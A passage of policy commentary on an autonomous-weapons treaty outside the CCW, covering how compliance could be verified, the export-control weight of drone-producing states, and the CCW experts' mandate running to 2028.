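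Autonomous weapons also make it harder to shame states outside the treaty. Landmines are easy to identify, but a drone that kills under its own control looks the same as one flown by a pilot, as the dispute over the Kargu-2 in Libya showed. A treaty outside the CCW would therefore need its members to record how each target was chosen and let someone inspect the records. Otherwise, members could honour the ban in public and still switch their drones to autonomous mode when an enemy jams the control signal.

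A treaty made outside the CCW would still be worth having if enough of the countries that make drones or their components joined, because their export controls could then cover sales to buyers that hadn't. Having Germany and Sweden join would help more than having a hundred states with no drone industry, but Germany said in September that the CCW was the right place for the work. The CCW experts' two-year mandate gives such governments a reason to wait until 2028. If the experts then recommend an instrument that only restates existing law, or can't agree on one, those governments will no longer have that reason to wait.
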